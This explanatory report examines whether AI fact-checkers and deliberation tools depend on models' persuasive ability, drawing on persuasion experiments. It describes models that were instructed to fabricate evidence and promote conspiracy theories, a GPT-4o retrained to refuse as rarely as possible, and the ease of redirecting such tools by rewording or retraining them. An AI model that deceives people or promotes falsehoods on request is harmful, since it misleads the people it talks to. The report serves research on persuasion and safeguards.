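# AI tools for reasoning and deliberation, and their dependence on models that can persuade

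## What are these tools, and why might they depend on the ability to persuade?

AI tools for reasoning and deliberation are programs that help people work out what is true, or help a group work out where it agrees. Some check factual claims, some estimate the odds of future events, some lay out the arguments in a dispute, and some draft a position that a group's members could share. Developers increasingly build all of these tools on general language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models can also change people's minds, often in whichever direction an operator asks.

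Someone might half believe that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals the government sprays to control behaviour. A chatbot instructed to correct this belief would explain that the trails are condensed water vapour and answer each doubt as it came up. The same chatbot, instructed to promote the belief, can build on the person's suspicion, supply real or invented facts that fit it, and answer doubts by arguing for the conspiracy. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reversal in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They wrote one set of instructions and reversed the goal for half of their participants.

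Decoupling means making a tool better at helping people reach accurate beliefs or fair agreements without increasing its power to move them towards anything else by as much. For example, developers would improve a chatbot that corrects false beliefs without equally improving one that misleads people. Whether this is possible may well depend on the tool.

### Four kinds of tool

An automated fact-checker judges whether the claims in a piece of text are true. Costello and colleagues built one to grade their own chatbots. One model splits the text into separate factual statements and discards those too vague to check. A second model, with live web access, scores the rest from 0 (false) to 100 (true).

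A forecasting aid takes a question about the future, usually with recent news, and returns a probability, sometimes with reasons. An argument mapper takes an essay or a discussion and returns a diagram of its claims, with lines showing which claims support or attack others. A consensus-finding tool takes the opinions of a group's members, and often their reactions to earlier drafts, and returns a consensus statement, a text meant to express a position that all of them can endorse.

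Fact-checkers, forecasting aids and argument mappers are epistemic tools, which are meant to help people reach accurate beliefs. Consensus-finders are deliberation tools, which help a group discuss, understand its disagreements or find a shared position. The categories overlap, since groups use argument maps too. The more important difference for this report is how much persuasive writing each tool has to produce. A forecasting aid can give a probability as a single number, while a consensus-finder has to write a statement that works only if people accept it.

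### How the underlying models work

A language model is a system trained to predict text. Developers feed it passages from a collection of writing and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers to make the words that really came next a little more likely. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by these models, puts the amount of writing at hundreds of billions of words or more. Some of that writing is persuasive, and a model that can continue an advert or a campaign speech has learned something about how people argue, even though no one set out to teach it that.

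After a model has been trained to predict text, post-training shapes how it behaves and what it aims for. Before post-training, the model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with three more questions. Developers train it on examples of good answers and then usually use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the kinds that score well more frequent.

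People cannot read and score millions of answers, so developers often hand the scoring to a reward model, a second model that they train to predict a score. In the standard recipe, people see two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives each answer a number *r*, and training adjusts those numbers until this formula fits the choices people made:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

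Equal scores give even odds, and a two-point lead gives A about an 88% chance of being preferred. The formula has no term for accuracy, so accuracy raises an answer's score only to the extent that the people comparing answers can recognise it and care about it.

The score could measure change in belief rather than approval. A developer could collect conversations in which people stated their beliefs before and after, train a reward model to predict the size of the change, and use it to train a chatbot or to pick the most effective of several draft replies. Jones and Bergen point out that reinforcement learning has already produced systems that play Go better than the people who built them, and argue that it could similarly find methods of persuasion that the operators do not understand.

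### Informing, persuading, manipulating

Much of the research on AI defines persuasion broadly, as changing what someone believes or intends through communication, whether the content is true or false. In this sense, a chatbot that explains condensation is persuading. Some authors use the word only for honest argument, but Jones and Bergen prefer the broad sense, partly because a person or model told to change someone's mind will tend to mix honest and dishonest methods.

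Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, often against their interests. Researchers contrast it with rational persuasion, the open use of reasons and evidence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead emphasizes that manipulation influences people without their full awareness or understanding.

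Paltering is misleading people with true statements. *Artful Paltering*, by Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, uses the sale of a car to compare it with two older categories. A seller who praises a faulty transmission lies by commission, and one who keeps quiet about it misleads by omission. A seller who palters might truthfully say that the car started every morning last winter, leaving the buyer with a false picture of its condition.

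Misleading truths are a problem for any rule that judges statements one at a time. Allenbach and Zeckhauser (2026) observe that if the law punishes only lies, misleading truths will flourish. Costello and colleagues note that a fact-checker that scores single claims has the same weakness, because a misleading truth contains no false claim to flag.

People disagree about where informing ends and persuading begins, partly because informing someone involves choosing which facts to give them. A doctor with five minutes for a patient must leave out most of what she knows about a treatment, and what she leaves out affects what the patient concludes. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as their example of where there is no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

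When a person selects what information to give, one can ask whether they meant to be brief or to mislead. Researchers disagree on whether language models have intentions at all, so Jones and Bergen look at behaviour instead. They define a system as strategically deceptive if it can produce true output but selectively produces deceptive output when its instructions or rewards favour that. An experimenter can test this only with a prior view of what is true, which Jones and Bergen concede is always provisional.

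*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion may use manipulative means even when it serves a good purpose, such as healthier habits or better learning. By the same reasoning, a fact-checker that frightened people out of a false belief would be manipulating them. Everyday cases are also contested. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about something she would prefer to do. Most people would call that manipulation, but it may not be if what she wants to do is seriously immoral. Noggle (2021) writes in *Manipulation in politics* that distinguishing manipulation from persuasion and other forms of power is important and difficult.

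One way to test whether a tool persuaded someone rationally is to ask whether they would keep the new belief after learning how the tool chose its material and what it left out. This test is demanding because the person has to see the omitted material to answer.

### Three claims about dependence

Someone who says that these tools depend on the ability to persuade could mean any of three things, and different evidence bears on each.

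The claim of shared competence is that a good tool needs the same underlying abilities as a good persuader. To talk someone out of a conspiracy theory, a chatbot has to identify the person's version of it, find the relevant facts, predict which ones will matter to that person, and explain them clearly. Jones and Bergen list much the same abilities as reasons to expect language models to persuade well, including wide knowledge, some capacity to represent what other people think, and the ability to tailor a message to its reader. If the claim holds, any improvement in a chatbot's ability to correct false beliefs will also make it more persuasive.

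Finding that the models best at correcting people are also best at misleading them would be weak evidence that both rely on the same skill, because more capable models tend to be better at nearly everything. A stronger test would be to train the persuasive ability out of a model and see whether the tool built on it gets worse. A tool does not depend on the ability to persuade if it remains as helpful after that training, or if it works just as well on a narrow system that cannot write an argument. The dependence could easily hold for a consensus-finder but not for a forecasting aid.

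The claim of shared target is about what developers train towards, which is often human approval or agreement. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on how AI could improve the way society forms its beliefs, argues that it is easier to measure whether you have persuaded someone than whether you have persuaded them of something true. A user can rate an answer in seconds, but it may take a year to find out whether the answer was true, and sometimes nobody ever does. A developer who wants a more helpful fact-checker will therefore be tempted to train it on how convinced its users are, which is also what a propagandist would train on. The overlap is greater for consensus-finding tools, because agreement is their purpose as well as the measure of their success. Forecasting tools can be trained on how events turn out, but Forethought expects forecasts of more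 than a year ahead to fall back on human feedback because of a lack of outcomes to train on.

Researchers could test the shared target claim by training one copy of a model on approval and another on checked accuracy, then having both argue for false statements. If the copy trained on approval moves people further towards falsehoods, the choice of target matters. If both copies are equally persuasive, the problem has another cause, perhaps competence. If training on approval makes a model more convincing only when it is right, human approval is a safer training target than the claim implies.

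The redirection claim is that someone can turn a finished tool to the opposite purpose, whatever its developers trained it to do. The pair of instructions about aircraft trails is the simplest example. How far a person can redirect a tool depends on their access. A user can only type requests, the company that runs a chatbot writes its standing instructions, and anyone who holds the model's internal numbers can retrain it. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan, in *Can AI persuade us?*, call AI persuasion a dual-use capability whose impact depends on how people design, deploy and govern the systems. Their view allows that a tool could be designed to resist redirection.

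The test is to give the same model the reverse instruction and compare how far people move towards the false belief with how far they moved towards the true one. A refusal counts against the claim unless rewording the request or retraining the model a little overcomes it. Operators can also mislead people with tools that write no arguments, for example by quietly making small changes to the probabilities from a forecasting tool that users trust.

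Some of these claims can be true of a tool when others are not. For example, the shared-target claim doesn't apply to a forecasting aid trained on outcomes, but the aid could still be redirected. A model might also have all of a persuader's skills and reliably refuse to use them to promote falsehoods. The shared-competence claim would then be true but much less worrying.

### The order in which technologies arrive

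If the tools and the models that can persuade depend on the same underlying capabilities, that limits a strategy called differential technology development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, describe it as influencing the relative timing of innovations to reduce a specific risk. Governments and funders would delay technologies that raise the risk and bring forward those that lower it.

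Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and sorts protective technologies by how they work. Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself, as carbon capture does with a fossil-fuel power plant. Defensive technologies reduce the danger without changing its source, and substitutes deliver the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does. Under this scheme, a fact-checker is a defensive technology against misleading persuasion, while training that stops a chatbot from misleading people is a safety technology. Forethought's version of the aim is "asymmetric persuasion", in which AI becomes better at persuading people of true things relative to its ability to persuade them of anything.

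Some technologies can't be built until others exist; telescopes, in Sandberg's example, require clear glass. Suppose that a good fact-checker and a good persuader both require the same general language model. If the model arrives at time T, and the fact-checker then takes *a* months to build and the persuader *p* months, they arrive at T + *a* and T + *p*. The fact-checker's head start is *p* − *a*, which doesn't depend on T. Funding that brings the general model forward therefore moves both dates equally, and only work on the later steps can change the order.

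The fact-checking chatbot's head start over a persuader may be even shorter if anyone can turn the finished chatbot into a persuader by rewriting its instructions. The head start then can't last longer than the rewriting takes, which may be an afternoon.

Sandberg expects the approach to work less well for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often both good and harmful. He thinks it is more promising when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and builds on something that already exists. If a tool does not need the general model, its arrival date does not depend on T, and funders can speed it up without also speeding up the model that can persuade.

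## What makes a language model persuasive?

If a language model changes people's minds through flattery or by exploiting personal details, developers could train out those behaviors and still build a good fact-checker on it. But if it does so by quickly finding facts that bear on a person's doubts, removing its persuasive ability would also remove much of what a fact-checker needs.

The most detailed evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 UK adults took part in its three experiments, which used 19 language models and 707 political positions balanced between left and right.

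Each participant rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in writing. Most then had a text conversation of two to ten exchanges with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated their agreement again afterwards. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points on this scale, between their average final rating and that of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

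The team also checked the accuracy of what the models told people, using a fact-checker like the one Costello and colleagues built. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search scored their accuracy. Two professional fact-checkers did the same for 198 messages. Their results correlated with the model's at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so the agreement is weaker evidence that the method scored the other models' claims correctly.

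Some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4.5's messages moved readers by 6.9 points, and its conversations moved people by 3.6 points more. GPT-4o's conversations moved people by 2.9 points more than its messages did. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained.

### Size, training and instructions

Larger models were more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the amount of computation that went into a model's initial training on text, and fitted this line to the results, where *a* is a constant:

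effect = *a* + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

Each tenfold increase in computation added 1.59 points, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The gain was slightly larger, at 1.83 points, among open models that the team had trained for conversation in the same way. It was 0.32 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, among models that companies had post-trained with their own undisclosed methods.

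Post-training probably explains why size mattered so little in the study. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or xAI's Grok-3 (9.1), although the team believed both were considerably larger. The August 2024 version moved them by only 8.6. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.5 points, more than the fitted line predicts for a hundredfold increase in computation.

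The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They fine-tuned two of Meta's open Llama models, with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The models were meant to learn whatever had worked in those conversations. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

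A reward model that predicted changes in belief did much better. The team made it by fine-tuning a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations. At each turn the Llama model, itself unchanged, drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. This selection added 2.32 points to a baseline of 7.3.

Selection helps more when the drafts differ more in persuasiveness. If the drafts' real persuasiveness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the reward model's scores correlate with it at ρ, the top-scoring draft of 12 will beat the average draft by about 1.63 × ρ × σ. With 20 drafts, the gain is about 1.87 × ρ × σ, so extra drafts soon add little. The reward model added only 0.63 points to the companies' own models, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that this is because those models produce more uniform replies.

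With the reward model choosing its replies, the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in a July 2025 preprint that this made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive models without going through the large companies' safeguards. But the small model only wrote the candidate replies. A copy of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, chose among them. The experiment therefore doesn't show that someone could get the same result without a large model.

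Personal information made little difference to how persuasive the model was. In some conditions the model received the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it. In others, the team used these and nine further details, such as age, ideology and party, to train the model or choose its replies. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to a baseline of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. However, the comparison models could still adapt to what people typed during the conversation, so the result measures only the value of having information in advance, and tailoring in general could matter more.

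The instructions given to the model mattered more than personal data. The team randomly gave each conversation one of eight prompts. A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while one told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two well-known techniques did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views before offering arguments.

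### Information density

Information density is the number of checkable claims that a model makes in a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the eight prompts, they found that prompts that produced more claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. The correlation was 0.77, with a very wide interval of 0.09 to 0.99. Across all experimental conditions, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, and for 75% among the companies' own models. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other prompts.

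This supports the claim of shared competence, since a model that can produce two dozen relevant facts in favour of a tax cut can do the same against a false rumour. Techniques that a developer might be happy to remove, such as reframing and using personal data, contributed little or nothing to persuasiveness.

The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness, though. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points the Llama models gained. The 0.30 figure comes from comparing prompts and may not carry over to the reward model. Even so, most of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps a better choice of claims or better wording. If so, a fact-checker may not need some part of persuasive skill, but these experiments don't isolate that part.

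### Persuasion and accuracy

A fact-checker also has to be accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50 out of 100, and 81% of claims did. But several of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses the replies (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
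| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate (larger Llama model) | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The prompt to use facts and evidence also lowered accuracy. With that prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. A model asked for two dozen facts may run out of reliable ones and start guessing, though the researchers didn't test this. They also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

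The evidence suggests that models don't persuade people by lying to them. The larger Llama model was no more persuasive when the team told it to use fabricated information, although this test was weak because the instruction increased the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims did not predict more persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant. The results suggest that people respond to the amount of apparent evidence and mostly can't tell which parts are false.

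If so, developers could make a persuasive chatbot much more accurate without making it much less persuasive. Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations is a small example of this decoupling. It made the Llama models more accurate and left them about as persuasive as before. The reward model's results are less encouraging because accuracy fell slightly, as the shared-target claim would predict for a model trained only on changes in belief.

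More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the open models with identical conversational training, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. This pattern did not hold among the companies' models. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The rate for GPT-3.5, a model more than two years older than GPT-4.5, was about 13 percentage points lower. These scores don't capture paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, because they rate each claim separately.

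Experiments on voters gave similar results. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. They also ran an experiment on a ballot measure about psychedelics. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that in the US experiment, with more than 2,000 participants, talking for about six minutes to a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. The effects on candidate preference were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts.

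The models in these experiments also relied mainly on facts and evidence, and those arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that AI persuasion can exploit gaps in what models know and spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". A simple truth constraint like this evidently doesn't guarantee accuracy.

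### Models against human persuaders

A model could be persuasive without being more persuasive than a person. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found no overall difference between models and humans across seven studies, which included 17,422 participants and 12 separate comparisons. They measured the difference with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between the model and human averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. The combined value was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Individual results varied widely, and they estimate that about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance.

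Hölbling and colleagues ended their search for studies in May 2025, and much of what they found was already dated. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used single written messages. When they analysed model, format and topic together, the models did worse relative to humans in single messages than in conversations, by 0.49 on the same scale. They treat this result cautiously, because an analysis with so many factors and only 12 results can easily fit noise.

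More recent models have clearly been more persuasive than people, including experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human or AI. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the three experiments on political attitudes, the researchers gave every model the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the earlier study. They compared the effects with those of a chat with an AI about a non-political topic.

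On ten UK policy questions, the AI models moved people by about 13 points, more than any of the human groups did. The best human group, 56 elite debaters including four world champions, moved people by 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the policy positions themselves, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. The top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament moved people by 7.2 points. Professional canvassers, half of whom had held about 10,000 or more such conversations in their careers, moved people by 6.9 points, and ordinary online workers moved them by 4.7.

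To help the humans catch up, the team then invited the debaters back, and 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards the debaters made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance. They still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

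The gap did close in a condition that held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's messages without limits averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Models don't reliably keep to a word limit, so the team reset the target every day to correct for past errors. For example, if the first half of the planned messages averaged 61 words and the goal was 51, the next target would be 41. Under these limits, the estimated difference in persuasiveness between the AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

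The limits cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across human and AI conditions, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Counting only accurate claims lowered this to 75%. After the team adjusted for the number of claims, no clear difference remained between AI and human persuaders. This is stronger evidence for information density than the 2025 experiments gave, but the limits changed speed and length as well as the number of claims. People also enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood in them.

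This suggests that a designer could make a fact-checking chatbot less persuasive by having it write shorter messages more slowly, but this may also make it less helpful. When the AI was under these limits, participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of its arguments both fell by about 12 points out of 100. However, those ratings are a poor guide to real learning, since inaccurate claims were as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were. People also didn't notice when a partner was unreliable. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the partner had lied or made things up. A developer who trained a chatbot on such ratings would have the same problem as one who trained it on changes in belief.

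In the last experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, Claude increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

### Outside a paid survey

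All these experiments paid people to take part, and it isn't clear how often people would have such conversations otherwise. Participants in the 2025 study could stop after two exchanges and still receive their fee, and on average they continued for seven, but people who sign up for online surveys have already agreed to spend the time. In their preprint, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues call this uncertainty about unpaid conversations perhaps the most important limit on their results, because long conversations full of information are the most persuasive and the hardest to get people to sit through. Nature Asia notes that participants in the election experiments also knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects might differ in a real campaign.

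The effects also fade. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in *Science* on the 2025 studies, describes AI as "effectively—although not extraordinarily—persuasive". That now looks too modest as a comparison with human experts, but it reasonably describes the long-term effect of one conversation on a person's politics.

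The doubt about attention is a good reason not to expect chatbots to swing elections just because they did well in these experiments. It applies less to fact-checkers and deliberation tools. People who use a fact-checker have a question and want to read the answer, and members of a group using a deliberation tool have usually set aside time for it. A propagandist who redirected such a tool would reach people already willing to have a long conversation full of facts.

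## Does a chatbot that corrects false beliefs spread them equally well?

In 2024, many psychologists thought that facts could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because people held these beliefs to meet needs such as a feeling of control. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested this view with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, summarized the description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which either argued against their theory or discussed a neutral topic, such as firefighters.

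The conversations lasted about eight minutes and reduced belief by roughly 20%. The drop was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. The effect in the first experiment had not measurably faded when the researchers contacted participants again after ten days and after two months. Political persuasion faded faster in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, where conversations with GPT-4o retained less than half of their effect after a month. A belief about who carried out the 9/11 attacks may be easier to change permanently than an opinion about taxes, but the experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

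Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, belief ratings fell below the midpoint for 27% of those who discussed their theory with the model. Sutton, an outside critic, argues in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories* that the longings behind such beliefs remain, and compares a conspiracy theory to junk food that leaves people hungry.

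A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true and one as misleading. The chatbot did not detectably reduce belief among people who had named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. This is only weak evidence that AI argues more effectively for true claims than for false ones, because just 1.2% of participants named a real conspiracy and the interval around the estimate ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise. Costello and colleagues left open whether AI would argue as effectively for falsehoods.

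### Why the corrections work

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed possible causes of the effect one at a time. With the original method, belief fell by 10.9 points. When they told the model to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it fell by only 3.8. No other change made a detectable difference, including telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presenting the conversation as a debate, and roughly halving the length of the replies. The experiment could not detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of these features may still matter a little.

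In one condition, the team told the model to inform people rather than persuade them. The model made much less effort to build rapport, and belief still fell by 11.6 points. A developer can therefore reduce false beliefs without asking the model to persuade. But the model still had to find facts that addressed each person's reasons, and the same ability also makes political chatbots persuasive.

The conversation may not be essential either. In a second experiment, with GPT-5.2, a dialogue reduced belief by about 13 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic. A single message that answered the person's stated reasons produced an estimated 79% of that effect (interval 58% to 101%). A search engine could provide something similar.

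The results don't seem to depend on one model or on people's deference to AI. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories in an experiment with 1,224 believers. Goel (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?*, describes an experiment in which everyone talked to GPT-4o but the researchers told people different things about their partner. Believing it was ChatGPT didn't increase the effect, though believing it was a human expert did. Goel points out that if the messages themselves are persuasive, almost anyone could use the same method to spread falsehoods cheaply.

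### When few facts are known

A model has much less information to draw on just after an event. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) describes one experiment run 3 to 11 days after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and another run about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the first event and 1,042 with such beliefs about the second. Half talked to a version of Google's Gemini that argued against their belief. The rest either read a fact sheet with 15 cited pieces of information or debated with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions.

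Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking conversation reduced belief in people's own theories by 7.0 points after the Trump shooting and 7.5 after the Kirk shooting. Compared with the fact sheet, it reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points. The fact sheet therefore reduced belief by only about 1.4 and 1.0 points, which explains Cornell University's figure, repeated in New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, that the chatbot was five to seven times as effective. Ratios like this are unstable when the smaller effect is close to zero. On a standard question about whether there was a cover-up of the Trump shooting, the fact sheet's effect was 3.8 points by the same subtraction and the chatbot's was 7.0, less than twice as much.

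Because almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the model used facts and logic less than in conversations about older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution, asked open questions and pointed people to credible sources. After Kirk's murder, when more information was available, it argued much as it did about older theories. But in 34 conversations it made the serious mistake of telling people that Kirk had not been murdered, presumably because its training data ended before his death.

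The longer-term results were mixed. Two months after the first Trump shooting, another gunman was found near him, and people who had talked to the debunking chatbot had about half the odds of believing the truth about this incident would stay hidden. In the follow-up to the Kirk experiment, the earlier conversation had no significant effect on answers about a later attack on a church.

The researchers can't be sure that the chatbot is arguing for the truth in this setting, because it was told to argue against conspiracy theories and some new ones may turn out to be right. Costello and colleagues say they hope the chatbot would fail in such cases, at least once evidence of the real conspiracy is available. A propagandist could also use appeals to caution to cast doubt on a true official account, but the experiments didn't test this.

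### Reversing the goal

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this question directly in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers accepted only those who rated it between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Starting near the middle gave participants room to move either way, but the results provide little evidence about committed believers or people who had always rejected the theory.

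The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to refuse as rarely as possible. The second used the standard GPT-4o, and the third added a truth constraint, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models with their normal safeguards. In every experiment except the third, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence for whichever side it argued.

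The truth advantage is the number of points by which the correcting chatbot lowered belief, minus the number by which the promoting chatbot raised it:

truth advantage = correction − promotion

For the standard GPT-4o, the difference is 12.9 − 11.9 = 1.0 point. A positive difference means the model was better at correcting than at misleading.

| Model | Promotion (points) | Correction (points) | Truth advantage |
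|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | +1.0 |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 4.6 | 11.0 | +6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | +9.2 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |

Without the constraint, GPT-4o was about equally good at correcting and spreading false beliefs, and the difference in either experiment could be due to chance. Its normal safeguards had almost no effect. Claude was better at misleading people and Gemini was better at correcting them, but the average truth advantage of Claude, Gemini and Grok was only 0.2 points. The estimates for each model are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts Claude's truth advantage between about −11.5 and −0.7 points.

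None of the four experiments had a control group, which makes small truth advantages hard to interpret. If people became *d* points more sceptical just by writing about a theory and rating it twice, the measured correction would be *d* points too large and the measured promotion *d* points too small, so the truth advantage would be 2*d* points too large. With a drift of one point, the standard GPT-4o's advantage of 1.0 would really be −1.0. A one-point drift couldn't explain the result with the truth constraint.

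The correcting chatbot produced more very large changes of belief, such as shifts of 40 points or more, even where the average effects were similar.

GPT-5.2, the fourth of the newer models, complied with only 21% of the requests to promote a conspiracy theory, compared with 88% for Gemini, 94% for Grok and 97% for Claude. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of cases and declined in most of the rest. People assigned to the promoting version ended up believing the theory 14.0 points less. Its truth advantage is therefore 14.0 points plus the effect of its correcting version.

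This is the best evidence so far against the claim that anyone can redirect a good correcting tool. GPT-5.2 also reduced belief by about 13 points in *Just the Facts*, so its tendency to refuse to mislead people evidently didn't stop it from correcting them. But the researchers tested its refusals with only one kind of instruction, and didn't try to retrain it as FAR.AI had retrained GPT-4o. The result shows that a developer can build a persuasive model that usually won't promote conspiracies when an operator asks, but not how easily a determined operator could get around its refusals.

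### How the truth constraint worked, and where it leaked

The truth constraint reduced the effect of GPT-4o's promotion of conspiracy theories from 11.9 points to 4.6, and left its corrections about as effective as before. These results come from separate experiments, and participants in the constrained one were on average about 11 years younger. However, participants within that experiment were randomly assigned to promotion or correction, so the comparison between those two is randomised. Corrections were also similarly effective in all three GPT-4o experiments, which suggests that the change in participants didn't matter much.

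Part of the reduction came from refusals. The constrained model didn't try to promote the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In the 60 of these conversations that the researchers read, the model had often started to present accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. These conversations lowered belief by an average of 14.4 points.

The other part came from weaker arguments. If *x* is the average effect of the conversations in which the model did comply, then:

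0.852*x* − 0.148 × 14.4 = 4.6

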